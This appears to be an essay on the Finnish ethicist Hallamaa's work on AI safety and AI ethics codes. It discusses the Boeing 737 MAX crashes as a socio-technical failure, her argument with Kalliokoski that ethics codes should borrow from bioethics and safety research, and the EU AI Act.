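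In both crashes, a faulty sensor confused the aircraft's computerised control system. The pilots could not correct the problem because they did not understand it. Boeing had changed the system when it updated the model and had not told them. Authorities then grounded almost 400 new aircraft for more than twenty months, which had never happened before in aviation.

Hallamaa and her co-authors used the final report of the US House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, to trace the causes further back than the sensor failure, which was only the last event in the chain. Boeing was competing for market share worldwide and wanted to cut costs and speed up technical inspections. Airlines did not want to pay for the extra pilot training that would be required if Boeing presented the changes as new. The company therefore kept quiet about them so that it could keep calling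 the aircraft essentially the same. Its engineers had made mistaken assumptions about the technology, its managers were unwilling to be open, and the public authorities supervised the company too weakly to correct these failings.

This is why Hallamaa and colleagues called safety a property of the whole socio-technical system, in which people, rules, organisations and technology work together and cannot be understood separately. A better sensor would have prevented these two crashes, but it would not have changed a company that hid alterations from pilots, and the next fault could have come from elsewhere. The three described safety as emergent, meaning that it is more than the sum of the measures people have taken and appears in how well the system adapts and corrects itself when something unexpected happens.

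The explanation of the 737 MAX crashes is relevant to AI, although one can object that the plane's control system was ordinary automation and did not learn anything. The explanation depends only on a company handing control to software without telling the people who must step in when the software fails. A learning system would make their task harder, because its behaviour can change after they have trained on it. The 2020 paper faces a more serious difficulty. If responsibility always lies with human beings, someone must be responsible for the crashes, but it is hard to say who when a fault has spread through a company and its regulator.

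Judged by this example, the published guidelines on AI ethics offered surprisingly little on safety. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked that AI pose no unreasonable safety risk, without explaining which risks it meant or what would make them unreasonable. The European Commission's expert group more or less equated safety with reliable operation. Bryant Walker Smith, an American legal scholar who writes on automated driving, had defined an automated driving system as unreasonably dangerous if it is less safe than a human driver or than the last automated system that caused an accident. Hallamaa and colleagues remarked drily that only dangers nobody has met yet then seem to count as unreasonable.

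Smith concluded that the safety of an automated vehicle ultimately depends on whether its manufacturer can be trusted. This conclusion looks inadequate after the Boeing case, in which airlines and pilots had trusted the manufacturer. Hallamaa and colleagues suspected that vague talk of safety in the guidelines served mainly to increase confidence in the new technology. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski extended this criticism to AI ethics codes in general in *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, a paper they submitted that September and published in 2022.

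### What machines could not do, and what they might become

In the 2021 article, Hallamaa and colleagues described how computers and people divide the work in an automated cockpit. Computers are better at routine control and at keeping to set limits of height and speed. The crew handle situations no rule covers, when someone has to choose between options with unknown consequences or invent an untried solution. Hallamaa and colleagues judged that AI systems, at least those of the day, could not replace people in such work.

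The qualification was wise, because by late 2026 AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. One can no longer justify keeping a human in the cockpit on the grounds that machines are generally unable to deal with unfamiliar problems. The argument from responsibility still holds, if one accepts the reasoning in the 2020 paper.

Hallamaa and her colleagues said little about more powerful AI. The 2021 article distinguishes narrow AI, which does particular tasks, from artificial general intelligence, which would handle many kinds of task as a human does, and from superintelligence, which would do most of them better. The three noted that popular scenarios often show robots taking over human work but rarely consider what widespread use of general AI, let alone superintelligence, would mean. They did not pursue the question themselves. They wrote that existing systems were mostly complicated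 calculating machines, some of which could learn, and that fully autonomous systems were still some way off. In its 2019 status report, the consortium had stated more firmly that general AI was not in sight.

In the article, Hallamaa and colleagues discussed existential risk, the danger that AI could end human civilisation or humanity itself, only by reporting what others had written. The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, treat safety partly as a matter of existential risk and include a warning that competition may lead developers to cut corners. Hallamaa and colleagues reported this without saying how likely they thought such a catastrophe was. They concentrated on power stations, hospitals and traffic, where AI was already in use. They ended by calling AI an aid that human beings had made to serve human beings, a description of its purpose that leaves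 open whether it will continue to serve them.

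## The 2022 argument about AI ethics codes, and her work since

In April 2022 Hallamaa and Kalliokoski published *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, which asks why AI ethics codes have had so little effect. By codes they meant the declarations of public bodies, the guidelines of professional associations and the checklists that companies write for their designers. They were not criticising academic philosophy about AI. They thought the writers of the codes had too narrow an idea of applied ethics, and that this might be one reason for the codes' weakness. Their argument has five steps:

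1. The writers of AI ethics codes assume that designers can take general principles and apply them to the cases they meet.
2. The available evidence suggests that such codes barely affect what designers decide.
3. Bioethicists started with the same model and had to revise it, because it did not match the way they resolved cases.
4. AI works inside socio-technical systems, and nobody can fix the outcomes of such systems in advance by laying down rules.
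5. AI ethicists should therefore borrow tools from fields that study how human action goes wrong and how to improve it.

### The codes and the evidence

Their main example was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines begin with ideals, then give advice on how to deliberate and choose goals, and add checklists that designers can work through routinely. The group wanted to protect European humanist values and give European companies an edge over American and Chinese ones, on the assumption that ethical products would sell. Hallamaa had relied on much the same assumption in the ETAIROS policy brief.

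The main evidence that codes change little comes from an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018). *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online.

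The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised it would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44, although students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

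The experiment measured what people said they would do, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect. The control group had been told that the company had strong ethical standards, so the researchers were comparing the code with a general reminder to be ethical rather than with nothing. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no effect. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski report only the negative result for software engineers. The evidence suggests that showing engineers a code does little by itself.

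Other writers had already suggested remedies. Thilo Hagendorff wanted families, schools and companies to cultivate virtues in the people who would design AI. Luciano Floridi wanted to hold everyone who had contributed to an outcome accountable for it. Others proposed a Hippocratic oath for technologists. All of these remedies leave it to individuals to apply ethics to their own work. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski doubted that they would have much effect on designers who had spent years learning to think in other terms and who worked under commercial pressure.

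Hagendorff had also given a simpler explanation, that nobody enforces the codes. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski mention this but do not test it against their own. If the problem is a lack of enforcement, legislators could keep the principles and add penalties, and the theory of applied ethics behind the codes would matter much less.

### What bioethicists had to revise

Bioethics grew out of new medical technology. In the 1960s the ventilator and the artificial kidney saved lives, but they also let doctors keep alive patients who would never regain consciousness. The philosophers and theologians who took up the ethical questions this raised came from rival traditions, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and the thought of Aquinas.

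Hallamaa and Kalliokoski use "principlism" to mean the view that bioethicists settle practical cases by applying general moral principles to them. Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Respecting her autonomy means accepting the refusal, while the duty to do good means treating her. The doctor can use these principles to describe the conflict well, but they do not resolve it.

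In the 1980s critics complained that this approach produced more theory and too little help. They favoured casuistry, which reasons from the particular case to the general. A casuist would compare the transfusion with cases on which people already agree, such as an adult's right to refuse surgery. But even a full description of a case does not tell anyone what to do. The casuist also needs at least one premise about what is good or right.

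Bioethicists responded with moderately general principles. The best known are Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four: autonomy, non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence and justice. Many writers use "principlism" as the name for these four principles, but Hallamaa and Kalliokoski treat them as a correction to principlism.

Bioethicists also borrowed reflective equilibrium from the political philosopher John Rawls. They compare judgements about cases, principles, background theory and facts, and revise whichever fits worst until they all support one another. The doctor may be certain that forcing a transfusion on a well-informed adult would be wrong, and so decide that beneficence does not cover help a person has refused. He then has to test the revised principle on a confused patient who refuses out of fear, and may have to revise it again. This method allows a judgement about a case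 to change a principle, which cannot happen if reasoning runs only from principles to cases.

The most important argument against the deductive model is that bioethicists' theories did not determine their answers. If bioethicists deduced their answers from their theories, those with different theories should give different answers. But Hallamaa and Kalliokoski report that bioethicists with different theories often agreed about what to do, and that those who shared a theory sometimes disagreed. They concluded that bioethicists were reaching their answers by some means other than deduction.

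Agreement alone does not prove this. A Kantian may object to deceiving research subjects because it uses them as mere means, and a utilitarian because it destroys trust in medicine. Both have deduced the same answer from different premises. Disagreement among people who share a theory is better evidence, though they may only differ about the facts. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Hallamaa's dissertation, which traced disputes about who counts as a person to differences between moral theories. Theory does seem to affect the answer, at least for questions about the embryo.

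The success of bioethics also worried Hallamaa and Kalliokoski. Around a hundred master's programmes now train bioethicists, and drug companies, biotechnology firms and for-profit review boards employ them. The bioethicist Carl Elliott had objected that their authority often comes from a seat on a board rather than from academic or clinical merit. Employed bioethicists also become loyal to their employers and may suggest improvements to a system when they ought to demand fundamental reform. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski feared the same for AI ethics and saw early signs of it. Hallamaa had first-hand experience of ethics boards, since she was chairing ETENE at the time.

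Yet medicine also offers evidence against their diagnosis. They acknowledge that researchers now need at least a nominal ethical review to carry out medical studies. Bioethicists achieved this with principles backed by committees that could stop a project, which suggests that the result owed a good deal to enforcement.

### Tools from safety research

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski based their case for a different approach on the idea of the socio-technical system, which Hallamaa had used in 2021 to explain the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An AI application usually works inside such a system, for example a tax service or a hospital's patient records. They added that different arrangements of the parts can produce the same result, and that the outcome may change with the situation. A rule for one component therefore cannot guarantee how the whole system will behave. They wanted ethicists to aim for resilience,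 a system's ability to keep performing its main task when circumstances change.

Safety researchers have studied such systems for about a century, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski describe four phases in how those researchers have thought about accidents. They first looked for faults in machinery. As machines became more reliable after the Second World War, they turned to human error and how people and machines interact. Disasters at nuclear plants and chemical factories in the 1980s drew their attention to organisations. In recent decades they have studied whole systems, and have asked what keeps work safe on ordinary days as well as what causes accidents. The Boeing investigation took this last approach. AI ethics codes focus on the individual designer, and in this they resemble the early accident models.

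Hallamaa had already made the case for these methods in a paper of her own, *What Could Safety Research Contribute to Technology Design?* (2021). She recommended three approaches:

- Normal Accident Theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another too quickly for anyone to step in.
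- Researchers on High Reliability Organizations study places such as aircraft carriers, where people do dangerous work with few accidents, and try to find out how they manage it.
- In a Just Culture, staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment, so that others learn from them, while recklessness still has consequences.

Perrow thought that some technologies were too dangerous to keep, however well people ran them, while researchers who study reliable organisations are more hopeful that good practice can be enough. An AI ethicist who turns to safety research will find rival theories there too.

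The other two tools deal with effects. Impact assessment means measuring an activity's good and bad effects, both expected and unexpected, and identifying who is affected. One AI conference had tried a simple version by requiring researchers to state the wider effects of their work. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski acknowledged that the researchers had little guidance and perhaps felt pressure to stress the benefits, but thought the exercise might still form a habit.

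A theory of change is an explicit account of how and why an action should lead to the result people want. Carol Weiss introduced the term in 1995, when she challenged the designers of community programmes to spell out their assumptions. Its users work backwards from the long-term goal, ask what each step requires, and compare this with what happened.

### An illustration: ranking requests for home care

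This example is invented and does not come from the paper. A city buys an AI system that reads health records and ranks old people's requests for home visits by urgency. A team using an ethics code would ask whether the ranking is fair, whether staff can explain it and whether the system protects privacy. These are good questions, but the team could answer all of them before the first visit and still miss problems that arise later.

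A safety researcher would look for trouble at every level, even if nobody had broken a rule and no single component had failed. The system may misread a record. A nurse who has seen it rank a hundred cases sensibly may not check the next one. The managers may have cut the telephone staff who used to notice when a caller sounded confused. Hospitals may start discharging patients earlier because home care now looks efficient, so the people on the list are sicker than those in the system's training data.

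For an impact assessment, the city would count falls and hospital admissions before and after the change, including among people whose requests the system ranked low. For a theory of change, it would start from the goal that old people live safely at home. To achieve that, visits must reach those in most danger, so the system must be able to identify them from their records. This last assumption is doubtful, because someone who never sees a doctor has little in their records and may look healthy. The city could discover this before buying anything.

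### Where the argument is weakest

If the city's real aim were to cut visits by a fifth without attracting complaints, the same methods would help it do so reliably. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski call resilience a morally acceptable goal if the system's main task is ethically sound, but they mention this condition only in passing and do not say how to establish it. The Volkswagen software did exactly what the company wanted. Only someone who asked whether the task was acceptable would have objected, and answering that question requires the principles again.

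People may also disagree about what counts as harm. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter that argues separately for a systems view, describes the criteria for identifying safety risks in complex social settings as unclear and contested. People agree that a plane should not crash, but not on how many visits an old man needs or whether his daughter should make some of them.

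Hallamaa and Kalliokoski hoped to avoid a conflict between ethics and profit, because safety researchers had learned to measure the financial losses from neglecting safety. They predicted that failing to deal with it would soon cost more than investing in it, but gave no figures for AI. The prediction also depends on who pays for the harm. By 2017 the emissions scandal had cost Volkswagen 30 billion dollars, according to McNamara and colleagues, but only because regulators caught the company. If an AI system harms people who cannot trace the harm or afford a lawyer, neglecting safety may still cost the company less than investing in it.

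Their advice for AI ethics is also in tension with their warning about bioethicists. They admire safety researchers for working closely with industry and want AI ethics to become less philosophical and more useful to designers. They think certain loyalties threaten bioethics, and ethicists who followed their advice would be exposed to the same ones.

The philosopher Emanuele Ratti has defended the kind of work Hallamaa and Kalliokoski criticise. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), he argues that some critics judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. In "ethics and AI", the ethicist asks whether a system's outputs or purposes conflict with commitments that society already has, such as privacy or fairness. This does not require great technical expertise. In "ethics in AI", people try to build those commitments into the data, the training and the model. Principles belong to "ethics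 and AI", and Ratti thinks they can serve their purpose there even if they do not specify what an engineer should build. Where he sets out principlism, he discusses an objection by Brent Mittelstadt, who had questioned how similar AI is to medicine, but does not discuss Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's argument.

His distinction answers part of their case. The home care example needs an ethicist of the first sort to object to the hidden aim of cutting visits, and blaming her for not repairing the software would be unfair. But Hallamaa and Kalliokoski were writing about documents that offer designers practical guidance, and it is fair to judge those by whether designers act differently after reading them.

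### The AI Act, before and after

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, while Hallamaa and Kalliokoski were working on the paper. They welcomed its attention to risk, a central concept in safety research, but found no systemic approach in it. In their view, the proposal again followed the deductive model, because it concentrated on high-risk systems and measured them against principles from sources such as the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

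This was only partly fair, because the proposal also required providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, as a safety researcher would recommend. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept these duties and the focus on high-risk uses. It added rules for general-purpose models, which can be built into many systems, and required some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. The law has moved towards impact assessment, although it still measures impact against a list of rights.

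Hallamaa returned to the Act after a workshop for doctoral students in spring 2024, in *Ethics is not a 15-minute box-ticking exercise*, a post she wrote with five others, including Snell and Floréen, for the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence. They say the law is in practice part of the product safety framework. They ask whether fundamental rights are the right measure for every AI system, since environmental harm may fall outside them, and whether the Act will encourage reflection or more checklists.

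### Later work and present post

The 2024 post shows most clearly how Hallamaa has used the argument since 2022. She and her co-authors repeat the criticism that checklists are too general for many settings and tempt people to fit their answers to the boxes. They also go further than the 2022 paper by arguing that impact assessments are not enough either. In their view, a project needs ethical reflection from the first plans to the end of the system's life, because society and the law change along with the technology.

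The emphasis shifted towards education between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 Hallamaa and Kalliokoski thought a practical approach would reach designers more easily than trying to educate everyone in ethical discourse. In 2024 Snell and colleagues called an understanding of AI ethics a crucial skill for computer scientists and urged Finnish universities to teach it to doctoral students in AI. Their reason was that an outside ethicist seldom knows a project well enough to evaluate it for the developers. The two positions are compatible if the teaching deals with the students' own projects, as the workshop tried to do. But the 2024 position returns to individual designers some of the responsibility that Hallamaa and Kalliokoski had wanted to move to the system.

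Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also discussed AI in everyday life in a University of Helsinki interview, *Artificial intelligence can optimise life, but we should accept human fragility*. Hallamaa saw advantages in machines. A satellite navigation system is more patient than a human map reader, and a chatbot in a care home can keep answering a question that a person with dementia repeats. But it cannot share that person's memories of the past. Many chatbots now store earlier conversations, which partly meets her objection, but they still have not shared the person's youth. She expected that a perfect AI partner might become irritating in time, and doubted that a language model could offer unsettling points of view.

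She was more worried about public services. People who need care but can reach only a machine or a call-back service will go elsewhere if they can, and may then be less willing to pay taxes for services they do not use. This continues her 2018 argument about the welfare state, where she described moving services online as one way for a society to abandon its citizens. She did not reject automation, and suggested that public systems might work better if they looked for a new route in each situation, as a navigation system does.

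EuropaWire (2024) distributed the interview as a press release on 26 September 2024, when Hallamaa was still professor of social ethics at Helsinki.
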